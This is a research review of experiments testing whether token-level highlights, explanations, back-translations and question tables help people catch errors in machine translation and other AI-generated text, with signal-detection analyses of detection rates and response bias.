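# Do token-level explanations help human reviewers catch errors in generated text?

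## What token-level explanations are and how their help is measured

Token-level explanations are marks on individual words or short phrases, meant to help a person judge a text. They may be colours that show where a language model's uncertainty was high, flags on suspected errors, links from a phrase to a supporting passage, or scores for the words that affected a model's decision. Language models now write translations, program code, summaries and answers to questions, and a person often has to decide whether to accept the result. The question is whether these marks help that person find mistakes, or only make them read faster and feel more confident while missing the same mistakes. The answer also matters for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI whose work people cannot easily check unaided.

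*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a model for a biography of Madonna. The model returns a fluent paragraph covering her birthplace, record sales and awards, including 20 Grammys. The number of Grammys is false, but nothing in the wording sets it apart. A reviewer who does not know the singer's career must either look up every fact or guess which ones to check. A mark on the false number would save most of that work. In this example, which the researchers chose to showcase their own method, a simple method based on the model's probabilities highlighted a true claim, while their refined method highlighted the Grammys.

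### Tokens and generation probability

A token is a word, part of a word or other short string of characters that a language model reads and writes as a single unit. The model produces text one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and one of those tokens is added to the output. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a study of programmers who correct AI-written code, uses the term "generation probability" for the probability that the model gave to a token in its context.

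Turning these numbers into colours takes only a little arithmetic. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed people AI answers to medical questions with the doubtful words in red. They dropped the punctuation, averaged the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens that make up each word, and converted the average into a score:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

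A word made of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 gets a score of about 0.29. Higher scores appear as darker red. Readers could hover over a word to see its exact value, or set a threshold so that only the most doubtful words stood out.

A low probability doesn't necessarily mean an error, though. Fadeeva and colleagues separate three reasons why a model may spread probability over many tokens. It may have several topics it could turn to next, such as the year someone graduated or the subject they studied. It may have several words for the same thing, such as "art" and "painting". Or it may be unsure of the fact itself, such as whether the person studied painting, acting or sculpture. Only this last kind of uncertainty concerns whether the text is true, but raw generation probabilities combine all three. The same problem occurs in code when a model names a new variable. Dozens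 of names would work, so each gets a low probability, and Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that a programmer may think the resulting mark indicates a bug.

The opposite failure, in which a model gives a high probability to something false, is probably worse for a reviewer. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of phrases, reports a version of this failure in measures that compare several answers to the same prompt. These measures give the lowest uncertainty when the model repeats the same false claim every time.

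### Four kinds of display

A display is whatever the reviewer sees besides the text under review. The table shows one short sentence with four kinds of display. The marks and scores are invented.

| Display | The sentence with its marks | What a mark means |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt highlight | Madonna has **won** **20** Grammy Awards and a Golden Globe. | The generating model gave this word a low probability. |
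| Error highlight | Madonna has won **20** Grammy Awards and a Golden Globe. | A separate detector, or a person, judges this word likely to be wrong. |
| Support highlight | Madonna has won 20 **Grammy Awards** (→ awards page, line 4) and a Golden Globe. | The linked passage supposedly supports this phrase. |
| Feature attribution | Madonna has won 20 (+0.41) Grammy (+0.18) Awards and a Golden (−0.05) Globe. | This word moved another model's verdict of "false" up or down by this much. |

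Each display gives the reader different information. The doubt highlight shows where the generating model had close alternatives. In the table, it falls on "won" because "received" would have fit equally well, and on "20" because other numbers were close alternatives. The reader cannot tell these two cases apart.

A support highlight shows readers where to look in the source text. *Traceable Text* (2024) tests this kind of link, from phrases in a generated summary to passages in the source. Readers still have to open the passage and decide whether it supports the phrase.

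In feature attribution, the sentence is instead the input to a model that classifies it, and the scores show how much each word moved that model's decision. Two widely used methods are LIME and SHAP, which borrows Shapley values from game theory. A high score on "20" explains the model's verdict of "false", but that verdict may be wrong.

Only the error highlight is a claim that something is wrong, and producing one takes more than the generation probabilities. Vasconcelos and colleagues first had nine programmers correct the AI's code, six per task, and scored each token by the share of them who changed it. In their example, the highlights based on generation probabilities fall on a harmless function name, while those based on predicted edits fall on a "1" that should have been "-1". *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) instead trains a detector that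 gives every token a probability of belonging to a "hallucinated" (made-up) entity. The training labels count an entity as hallucinated if the evidence doesn't support it or if there was too little evidence to decide, so a flag can mean that the entity is wrong or only that it is unconfirmed.

Detectors sometimes mark correct words and miss wrong ones. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures these mistakes by precision, the share of marked words that need correction, and recall, the share of words needing correction that are marked. The same measures work for whole sentences. In an experiment by Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), reported in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, the model GPT-5 flagged sentences in AI answers about fictional company documents. It flagged all 104 sentences that the researchers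 had labelled as contradicting the documents or going beyond them, along with 19 sound ones, for a recall of 100% and a precision of about 85%. The setting was favourable because GPT-5 had also written the material. When recall is lower, more errors go unmarked, and *SpanUQ* warns that someone who sees a partly highlighted answer may reasonably assume that the rest has been checked when it has not.

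### What the studies measure

Suppose a reviewer gets a batch of items, some right and some wrong, and must accept or reject each one. The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer rejects. The two rates must be read together, because a reviewer can reach a detection rate of 100% by rejecting everything.

Studies usually record more than this. Villavicencio and colleagues logged the time per question, the accuracy of the final answer, and whether people clicked on links or searched the web. They also asked how confident people were in the AI's answer and in their own, and, at the end, how much they trusted the system. They measured agreement with the AI too, which is informative only when researchers separate the items where the AI is right from those where it is wrong.

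Over-reliance means accepting AI output or advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output or advice that is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found that researchers do not yet agree on how to measure either. Some use a stricter definition, such as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which counts over-reliance only when a person was right at first and then switched to wrong advice, on the grounds that someone who already agreed with the AI has not shown whether they relied on it. This definition requires people to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies. An initial answer is hard to collect when people are reviewing AI-generated text, because they have nothing to judge until the text appears, so the wider definition fits those experiments better.

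In a between-subjects experiment, each person uses one display and researchers compare the groups. Villavicencio and colleagues did this with 192 people in four groups of 48. In a within-subjects experiment, each person uses every display, usually in rotated order. This removes differences in skill between groups, but practice and tiredness can carry over from one display to the next. Kamei and colleagues used this design, with 12 people each using four displays. Many researchers also plant errors so that they know which items are wrong, though planted errors may be more common or easier to spot than those reviewers see at work.

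### How overall accuracy and stated preference mislead

In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 16 of the 22 studies used overall accuracy as an outcome, meaning the share of all items that people judge correctly. This measure combines performance on right and wrong items, so if few items are wrong, even a large difference in how well people catch them barely changes overall accuracy.

An older experiment shows this clearly, although it used pictures of food instead of text. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people whether the fat content of a meal was above a given level. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right three times out of four. Its recommendations came with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two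 explanations. When the AI was wrong, however, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs and only 48% with the ingredient list. When the AI was right, the list did slightly better, at 81% against 78%. Because the AI was right on most items, the 15-point gap on the items that matter most for oversight shrinks to about 1.5 points in overall accuracy.

Participants tended to favor the AI that helped them less. Asked to choose, 63% preferred the AI with the ingredient list and 65% trusted it more. But when Buçinca and colleagues had 11 other people do the same task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs. The researchers suspect that talking made people think harder about the explanations.

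Kamei and colleagues found a similar result with marked text. They tested twelve people's grasp of the facts with multiple-choice questions, a less direct measure than a detection rate. People answered 78.1% correctly without highlights and 84.4% with suspect sentences highlighted in a single colour. They scored 87.5% when separate colours distinguished contradictions from unsupported claims, and 86.9% when written explanations were added to those colours. Participants nevertheless ranked the richer displays as more useful, including the one with written explanations. Twelve people are too few to show that the explanations added nothing, but a designer relying on the rankings alone would have assumed a gain that did not appear in the quiz scores.

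Questionnaires about trust have the same weakness. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) argues that what matters is whether the trust is warranted, which even a perfect measure of trust would not show.

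### Sensitivity and response bias

A higher detection rate can also be misleading. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of correct items without a display, then catches 75% and wrongly rejects 35% with one. The display may have made the reviewer better at telling wrong items from correct ones, or just more willing to reject items.

Signal detection theory, a set of methods from the study of perception, separates these two possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it for people who look for errors in AI outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task. Sensitivity is how well a person detects errors. Response bias is how ready the person is to report one, given the same evidence. The usual measures are d′ (read "d prime") for sensitivity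 and the criterion c for response bias:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the reviewer rejects right and wrong items equally often. A reviewer is reluctant to reject items if c is positive and ready to reject them if c is negative.

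| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60% (z = 0.253) | 75% (z = 0.674) |
| False alarm rate | 20% (z = −0.842) | 35% (z = −0.385) |
| d′ | 0.253 + 0.842 ≈ 1.10 | 0.674 + 0.385 ≈ 1.06 |
| c | −½ × (0.253 − 0.842) ≈ 0.29 | −½ × (0.674 − 0.385) ≈ −0.14 |

Reviewers' sensitivity has not improved and, if anything, has fallen slightly. They catch more errors only because their criterion has shifted, making them more willing to report an error. An instruction to be stricter might have had the same effect without any marks.

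The display's effect on overall accuracy depends on how common errors are. Among 1,000 items of which 100 are wrong, the display leads the reviewer to catch 15 more errors but also to reject 135 more sound items, and overall accuracy falls from 78% to 66%. If half the items are wrong, overall accuracy is 70% with or without the display, so someone who looked only at that figure would conclude that the display had no effect. In the batch of 1,000, the shift toward rejection can still be worthwhile if missing one error does more harm than nine needless rejections.

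Bias can also shift towards acceptance. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw no uncertainty display accepted 51.7% of the AI's wrong answers and 82.7% of its right ones. With coloured words, they accepted 57.3% and 88.6%. Overall accuracy changed little, from 65.7% to 64.8%. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a detection, the two formulas applied to these group averages give a d′ of 0.90 without the colours and 1.02 with them, and a criterion that rises from 0.49 to 0.69. These figures are rough, and the study found no significant evidence that the colours changed how much people's agreement depended on whether the AI was right. The simplest interpretation is that colours meant to convey doubt made people more willing to accept the AI's answers.

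The sign of the criterion c depends on what counts as a "yes". In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "yes" means taking the AI's advice, so a negative c indicates a tendency to accept it. z has no finite value at rates of 0% or 100%, which a person who sees only a few errors can easily reach. Researchers then adjust the counts slightly. For example, *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a perception experiment, adds half a count in such cases.

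The criterion also depends on how often people encounter errors. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake identity documents, the share of fakes shifted the criterion but had no detectable effect on d′. Experiments on generated text tend to contain many errors. Half of the AI answers in the medical study were wrong, and 63 of the 100 answers that Kamei and colleagues prepared had at least one planted error. Reviewers who see far fewer errors in their daily work may well be more willing to accept what they read, and would then catch a smaller share of errors than they would in an experiment.

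## Professional translators correcting machine translation with marked words

Machine translation is a natural first test because professional translators already correct its output, a job called post-editing. Researchers in word-level quality estimation try to predict which words the translators will have to change, without a human translation to compare against. They have mostly scored their systems against past corrections, and only a few have shown the marked words to working translators.

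*Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output* (Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues, 2021) was among the first studies to test whether marked words help translators correct machine translation. Seventeen people, all but one of them professionals, corrected 32 Wikipedia sentences that a system had translated from English into German. Every word appeared in a shade of red or green. Some of the colours came from a real error detector with an F1 score of 63.5%, and the rest imitated detectors scoring 75%, 85% and 95%. (F1 is an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high.) To imitate a better detector, the researchers flipped some of the correct labels, most often on nouns, since a real detector had most trouble with them. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated the helpfulness of the four levels at 1.5, 3.25,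 7 and 8 on average. They also worked faster with the better marks. Shenoy and colleagues concluded that a detector needs an F1 of at least 80% to be useful.

The evidence for that threshold is weak. Everyone in the experiment worked with marks, so the results show that good marks are better than bad ones, but not whether they are better than no marks. The researchers judged quality by how closely each corrected sentence matched a single reference translation, and they acknowledge that this only confirms that marks pointing towards a reference lead people to it. They also report the same t value, 1.746, for all eight tests of ratings and preferences. This is the 5% significance cutoff for a one-sided test with 17 people, so the strength of these effects is unknown.

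Eo, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Word-Level Quality Estimation for Korean-English Neural Machine Translation*, extended word-level error detectors to Korean and English, using training data that needed no human labelling. They compared detectors with one another but did not test whether the detectors help editors.

### An experiment with a control group

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) added the missing condition. They recruited 42 professional translators, half translating from English into Italian and half into Dutch. For each language, three translators made corrections that later served as highlights, twelve took part in the main experiment, and six judged the results.

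The main task had 51 documents with about 6,800 English words, split evenly between biomedical abstracts and social media posts. NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model from Meta, translated them. The researchers kept only documents in which XCOMET, an automatic error detector, predicted between 3 and 20 errors.

The twelve translators in each language first edited a few practice documents with XCOMET's highlights. The researchers sorted the translators by speed into fast, middle and slow groups, then randomly assigned one person from each group to each of four conditions: no highlights, doubt highlights, error highlights from XCOMET, and "oracle" highlights based on other people's corrections. After the main task, everyone edited another small batch without highlights.

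### Where the marks came from

The researchers meant the oracle highlights as a best case. Three translators corrected the texts in advance with their usual tools. The researchers then marked a passage as a minor problem if two of the three had changed it, and as a major problem if all three had. The experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues used the same idea for its edit-based highlights in AI-written code.

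XCOMET is a large neural network trained on translations in which people had marked the errors. It takes the source and the translation together as input and gives each token a probability of belonging to a minor, major or critical error. Sarti and colleagues used its default labels, without showing the model's confidence in each one, and counted critical errors as major.

The researchers derived the doubt highlights from the translation model itself, using a method called Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a neural network, normally only during training, to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one part. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training. The researchers computed the probability of every token in the finished translation ten times, with different parts switched off each time, and used the variance of each token's ten log probabilities as the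 measure of doubt.

Variance across runs can rank words differently from a plain generation probability. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.2 in all ten runs, and another has 0.9 in five runs and 0.1 in the other five. The average log probability is −1.61 for the first word and −1.20 for the second, so a display based on average probability would mark the first as more doubtful. But the variance of the log probability is zero for the first word and about 1.2 for the second. The first word may have several good synonyms, like "art" and "painting" in the earlier example. The second word's probability depends on which parts of the network are active, which suggests that the model has not learned the word reliably.

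The variance method matched the oracle corrections better than the trained detector, XCOMET. Its average precision, a summary of precision over all thresholds, was 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch. XCOMET scored 0.16 and 0.19, and plain log probabilities scored about 0.1 in both languages. The comparison slightly favors the variance method, because the researchers chose it partly for how well it matched those same corrections.

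### Speed and the amount of editing

No kind of highlight made translators systematically faster at editing. Fast translators stayed faster than slow ones regardless of highlighting. A statistical model that included the translator's identity and the segment being edited explained 93% of the variation in editing time, compared with only 41% without that information.

The effect of highlights on speed also varied with the type of text. Two thirds of the translators who had highlights worked up to twice as slowly on biomedical texts as they later did without them. On social media posts, the same proportion worked up to three times faster with highlights. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is marked, but can quickly fix clumsy style marked in a post. The comparison is rough because translators always did the batch without highlights last,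 and it had only two biomedical documents.

The paper also reports that highlights significantly sped up the Italian editors. However, its statistical model of editing time has positive coefficients for Italian with each kind of highlight, which would mean slower work, so this result is best left aside.

The amount of editing changed more clearly, rising with marks for Italian and falling for Dutch. Italian editors without marks changed 5% of the characters, and those with marks changed 12% to 16%. For Dutch, the figures were 14% without marks and 9% to 11% with them. Sarti and colleagues describe this contrast as consistent across translators and suggest that cultural factors may play a part.

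Their breakdown by speed suggests a simpler explanation for Dutch, because almost the whole fall comes from one translator who edited heavily without marks. Each condition had one fast, one middle and one slow translator, so each figure in the breakdown for editing without marks describes one person. The middle Dutch translator without marks changed 19% of the biomedical text and 32% of the social media text, while the averages for middle translators across all four conditions were 11% and 17%. The fast one (2% and 7%) and the slow one (10% and 18%) were close to the averages for their groups (3% and 6% for fast translators, 12% and 18% for slow). The Italian rise appears at all three speeds, which makes it more believable, though it is still based on only three people without marks.

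### Laying the marks over edits by people who never saw them

If editors change marked words more often than unmarked ones, they may be correcting real problems or reacting to the marks. Sarti and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a method they call projection.

They began with the editors who saw a given set of highlights, and computed the share of marked characters that these people changed and the share of unmarked characters that they changed. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio:

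Λ = P(edited | marked) ÷ P(edited | unmarked)

A ratio of 4 means that translators were four times as likely to change marked text as unmarked text. The researchers also computed the ratio for translators who had worked without highlights, applying the same marks to their edits afterward. These translators could not have reacted to the marks, so a ratio above 1 means that the marks fall on places that translators change anyway. As a baseline, the researchers placed the same amount of highlighting at random, which gave ratios of 1.20 for Italian and 1.14 for Dutch.

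The table gives the results. The shares for unmarked text follow from dividing the published shares for marked text by the published ratios.

| Highlights | Marked text changed: marks seen / not seen | Unmarked text changed: marks seen / not seen | Ratio: marks seen / not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, oracle | 37% / 18% | 8% / 3% | 4.62 / 6.00 |
| Italian, doubt | 25% / 11% | 11% / 4% | 2.27 / 2.75 |
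| Italian, XCOMET | 28% / 14% | 14% / 4% | 2.00 / 3.50 |
| Dutch, oracle | 26% / 28% | 6% / 11% | 4.33 / 2.55 |
| Dutch, doubt | 20% / 22% | 8% / 12% | 2.50 / 1.83 |
| Dutch, XCOMET | 24% / 28% | 7% / 12% | 3.43 / 2.33 |

All the ratios for people who had not seen the marks are well above the random baseline, so even the automatic highlights helped predict where translators would make changes.

For Italian, the ratios are higher when nobody could see the marks, because editors who had highlights also changed the unmarked text much more often. In 1,000 characters of which XCOMET marks 120, editors without highlights would change about 17 of the marked characters and 35 of the others, while editors with highlights would change about 34 and 123. Roughly five sixths of the extra editing falls outside the marks, so the highlights did not simply concentrate edits on the marked text. They may have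 made editors more willing to change anything, which would be a shift in response bias, or the editors in those conditions may have been more thorough to begin with. Projection cannot distinguish between these explanations because it compares different translators.

Dutch translators changed the marked text about equally often whether or not they could see the marks, but they changed the unmarked text less often when the marks were visible. Sarti and colleagues conclude that Dutch editors concentrated on the highlighted passages. If so, the marks may have drawn attention away from the rest of the text, which would be a serious problem wherever a detector misses an error. But the comparison again depends on the one Dutch translator who edited so heavily without marks.

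### Planted errors and remaining errors

The clearest evidence for highlights comes from 13 serious errors that the researchers inserted into the translations. They reversed statements, altered numbers and acronyms, and in one Italian abstract replaced alkaline phosphatase with protein kinase, a different enzyme. Editors without marks corrected 44% of these errors, compared with 60% for those with doubt highlights or XCOMET's marks and 63% for those with oracle marks. The paper describes this as 16–20% more, but those are percentage points, and the relative gain is closer to 40%.

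With six editors per condition and 13 errors, the editors in each condition had 78 chances to correct an error. The gain is about 13 to 15 additional corrections, which are not independent because a careful editor will catch several. There is no count of correct passages that editors changed needlessly, so we can't calculate their false alarm rate or d′, or rule out that the Italian editors caught more errors just because they edited more.

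Whether editors corrected a planted error did not depend very closely on whether it was marked. Doubt highlights covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, and editors still left two in five uncorrected. One error removed the "no" from "No significant differences were found", which reversed a medical result. Half of the editors without marks restored the word, but only a third of those with doubt highlights did. By contrast, none of the editors without marks corrected either of two wrong acronyms in one segment, while more than half of those with oracle highlights did, even though one of the acronyms had no oracle mark in either language.

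Highlights may also lead editors to miss errors that are not marked. All six editors without highlights removed a phrase that the researchers had added to one translation. XCOMET did not flag the phrase, and only half of the editors who relied on its highlights removed it. Six people are too few to confirm this effect, but it is what we would expect if editors assumed that unmarked text was correct.

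Quality judgements give a wider view than the planted errors. The six judges in each language marked the remaining errors in 148 segments and scored each version from 0 to 100. The scores barely separated the conditions. The error counts, averaged over the three translators in each condition, did separate them:

| Version | Italian: major / minor errors | Dutch: major / minor errors |
|---|---|---|
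| Uncorrected machine translation | 55 / 95 | 39 / 95 |
| Edited without highlights | 19 / 79 | 24 / 77 |
| Edited with doubt highlights | 42 / 77 | 18 / 66 |
| Edited with XCOMET highlights | 28 / 71 | 30 / 104 |
| Edited with oracle highlights | 6 / 38 | 32 / 88 |

Italian editors with oracle marks left far fewer errors than those without marks, while Dutch editors with oracle marks left somewhat more. Doubt highlights showed the opposite pattern, with more errors in Italian and fewer in Dutch. Italian editors with doubt highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without marks but still left twice as many major errors, so much of the extra editing did not improve the translation. In both languages, editors with XCOMET's highlights left more major errors than those without highlights. Each figure comes from three editors, so one meticulous or careless editor could produce any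 of these differences.

Studies without marked words also show how much editors differ. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), a comparison of several translation systems, found that text from one of the weaker systems scored poorly after translators corrected it, but not after experts in language technology did. Groups of three are too small to average out differences this large.

### The translators' own view

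In questionnaires after the main task, translators generally found the highlights fairly accurate but not useful. Most said the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Some noticed that the highlights missed errors, so they began to ignore the highlights and check every sentence. Only one editor with oracle highlights said they made the work faster and easier.

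The translators disliked a display that probably helped them with the planted errors, whereas people in the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues preferred the explanation that helped them less. The translators may not have noticed the help because it was rare. There were only 13 planted errors in 325 segments, among hundreds of marks that didn't lead to an error.

Translators generally rated the doubt highlights as more useful than the more accurate oracle highlights, according to *Can Word-level Quality Estimation Inform and Improve Machine Translation Post-editing?*, an earlier report from Imminent, the research centre that funded the experiment.

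### Why near-ideal marks gained so little

Part of the answer is that the oracle marks were imperfect. They show where two of three translators made a change, and translators change different things. A follow-up study, *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), compared six professional edits of the same texts in each language. Each translator's edits, scored against those of the other five, reached an average F1 of only 0.41, compared with 0.27 for random marks and 0.37 for the best version of XCOMET on this material. Even professionals therefore cannot reach the 80% target set by Shenoy and colleagues when they are scored against each other's corrections, rather than against one fixed set of labels as in that work. A detector cannot predict an editor's changes much better than other editors can.

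Translators also change words that are not errors, because rewriting a clumsy sentence replaces sound words along with bad ones. *Rethinking the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement* had expert translators mark the badly translated words directly, and found that labels derived from corrections often conflict with the experts' judgement. An oracle mark may therefore reflect two people's preferences, and a third translator who leaves the passage alone has not necessarily missed an error.

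The way professionals work probably matters at least as much. A post-editor has to compare every sentence with the source anyway, so a mark saves little searching. It may even add work, because the translator must check marked words that turn out to be fine. Readers who do not know the target language, however, have no other way to find a suspicious word. The translations were also good to begin with. Imminent gives their median XCOMET score as 0.952 out of 1, so most segments had little room for improvement.

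A highlight shows where a problem may be, but the translator still has to work out what it is. One participant complained that "you had to edit not just the highlighted word but the entire sentence". The researchers suggest adding proposed corrections to the highlights so that translators can see why a passage is marked, but they did not test this in their experiment.

### Newer models and later experiments

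NLLB is an old system, and language models now do much of the translation it was used for. In the follow-up by Sarti and colleagues, human annotators marked about 5% of tokens as errors in translations by one such model, Aya 23. Editors changed about 17% of tokens in the QE4PE texts, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because editors also change words that are not wrong. Rarer errors are harder to mark well, and even the best detector reached an F1 of only 0.24 on the Aya translations. QE4PE's uncertainty highlights also cannot be produced for Aya, because they require dropout and Aya's layers have none.

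Most later experiments did not measure how many errors remained in the corrected text. In *TranslationCorrect*, Wasti, Hung and colleagues (2025) asked 12 volunteers to correct eight sentences each, two per condition. The volunteers rated the mental demand at 4.17 in the researchers' editing tool without marks, 2.92 with XCOMET's marks, and 2.67 with marks and explanations from GPT-4o. The study did not count the errors they caught, so the lower ratings could mean that the marks helped or that the volunteers checked less.

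In two other experiments, evaluators marked errors in a translation without correcting them. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave evaluators a text with the suspected errors already marked in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds with no loss of quality. Time per marked error also falls if people leave more marks in the text, so this measure may overstate the saving.

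In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google, 2025), professional translators revised existing sets of error marks, some made by people and some by automatic systems. Starting from automatic marks reduced the time needed by only 12% for Chinese to English and 2% for English to German. The translators marked 1.7 to 2 new errors for every one the system had marked, and their final marks agreed better with a carefully revised human standard than marks made from scratch did. Familiarity may account for part of this, because they had already evaluated the same translations once. Translators who revised their own earlier marks also found new errors, 30% to 41% as many as they had marked before.

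Riley and colleagues also tested how professionals respond to wrong marks, which QE4PE did not. In one document per language pair, they added false marks, labelled as major errors, to words that none of three earlier evaluators had faulted. Translators left 13% of these marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. The median translator left 9% and 14% unchanged, respectively, but one English-to-German translator left 79%.

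## People deciding whether to share a translation they cannot read

The translators in QE4PE could check a marked word against the source, but most people who use machine translation know only one of the two languages. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 452 museum visitors Spanish messages with English translations and asked which of two pictures fitted each message. Visitors who did not know Spanish did not rate faulty translations reliably lower than correct ones, even when the English was clumsy. The researchers concluded that these visitors relied on the translations mostly because they had no way to assess them.

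Someone who sends a translation they cannot read is in a harder position, because they cannot check the output themselves. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) studied this situation in *Should I Share this Translation?* with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Participants imagined reading official COVID-19 guidance and wanting to pass it on to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 sentences, they decided whether the translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual check first, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They judged each sentence first without a display, then again with one of four randomly assigned displays. The researchers excluded one person who failed the attention checks, leaving 18 people for each display.

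People wrote the translations, and GPT-4o then altered most of them. Five bilingual annotators labelled 40 of them, and the researchers kept 20 on which most annotators agreed. Of the ten safe translations, five had no error and five had a harmless one, such as a synonym or a misspelling. Nine of the ten unsafe translations had a critical error, usually a word or phrase whose meaning had changed.

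### One translation with four displays

Suppose the English sentence is "Some patients have very mild symptoms, similar to a cold", and the Spanish reads "Algunos pacientes tienen síntomas muy graves, similares a los de un resfriado", where "graves" means "severe". The English sentence and the questions below come from an example in the researchers' prompts, but the Spanish error and the rest of the table are invented.

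| Display | What the participant sees |
|---|---|
| Error highlights | Algunos pacientes tienen síntomas muy **graves**, similares a los de un resfriado. (The colour means "critical".) |
| Explanation | The translation is mostly accurate, but "graves" means "severe", which reverses the meaning of "mild". |
| Back-translation | Some patients have very severe symptoms, similar to those of a cold. |
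| Question table | What kind of symptoms do some patients have? Source: very mild symptoms. Translation: **very severe symptoms**. <br>What are the symptoms similar to? Source: a cold. Translation: a cold. |

XCOMET, the detector in QE4PE, produced the highlights. The language model Llama 3 70B wrote the explanations, and Google Translate produced the back-translations. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes how the question tables are made. GPT-4o lists the facts in the English sentence, and a classifier removes any that contradict the sentence. Llama then writes questions about the remaining facts and answers each one twice, once from the English source and once from the back-translation. Matching answers appear in orange and the others in blue.

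### Decisions before and after

Besides the share of correct decisions, the researchers calculated confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA):

CWA = (1 ÷ N) × Σ sᵢ × (cᵢ ÷ 5)

N is the number of decisions, sᵢ is +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, and cᵢ is the confidence rating. Confident mistakes lower the score the most. However, the score can rise even if decisions don't improve. Someone who gets 12 of 20 decisions right scores 0.12 if they rate their confidence 3 every time and 0.20 if they rate it 5.

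| Display | Accuracy: alone / with display | CWA: alone / with display | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% / 64.7% | 0.156 / 0.239 | 36 of 360 (10.0%) | 52 (14.4%) |
| Explanation | 63.4% / 69.3% | 0.232 / 0.353 | 48 (13.3%) | 69 (19.2%) |
| Back-translation | 60.3% / 71.6% | 0.188 / 0.388 | 26 (7.2%) | 68 (18.9%) |
| Question table | 65.9% / 76.5% | 0.282 / 0.488 | 28 (7.8%) | 68 (18.9%) |

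Accuracy rose significantly with every display except the error highlights. The group with question tables finished highest, though it was the most accurate before it saw the tables. Back-translation raised accuracy slightly more, by 11.3 points compared with 10.6 for the question tables.

Explanations, back-translations and question tables each led people to correct almost the same number of wrong answers. Explanations did worse overall because they also led people to abandon 48 right answers, nearly twice as many as the other two did.

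The paper's counts of changed and unchanged answers also allow a rough estimate of sensitivity, if holding back an unsafe translation is treated as a detection.

| Display | Detection rate: alone / with display | False alarm rate: alone / with display | d′: alone / with display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 47% / 54% | 27% / 25% | 0.53 / 0.76 |
| Explanation | 53% / 68% | 27% / 31% | 0.68 / 0.97 |
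| Back-translation | 51% / 62% | 31% / 19% | 0.52 / 1.19 |
| Question table | 54% / 69% | 22% / 15% | 0.86 / 1.53 |

Explanations raised the detection rate about as much as question tables did, but people with explanations also held back more safe translations. Part of the gain from explanations therefore came from a shift in response bias toward rejecting translations. Back-translations and question tables raised detection while reducing false alarms, so a greater readiness to reject cannot explain their gains. People with question tables still approved about three in ten unsafe translations.

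Participants' ratings did not show this difference. They rated explanations, back-translations and question tables equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5. Error highlights got the lowest rating for helpfulness, 3.83, and the highest for mental burden.

### Why a mark on an unreadable word gives little to check

A reader who cannot read Spanish and sees "graves" highlighted still does not know what the word means. A highlight on a correct word would look just as convincing, so the reader can follow the detector or ignore it but cannot tell when it is wrong. One participant complained that the display "doesn't tell me what the highlighted translated words mean".

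Back-translation puts the error into a language the reader knows. The reader can then see that "very severe" and "very mild" are different, and that "similar to those of a cold" is a harmless rewording. The question table also picks out the facts to compare and colours the mismatches. "If the statement is blue, I double check the phrase again," one participant wrote. The blue text is a kind of error highlight, although Ki and colleagues class the table as implicit feedback, in contrast to highlights and explanations. The success of the blue text suggests that marks can help when they fall on words the reader understands.

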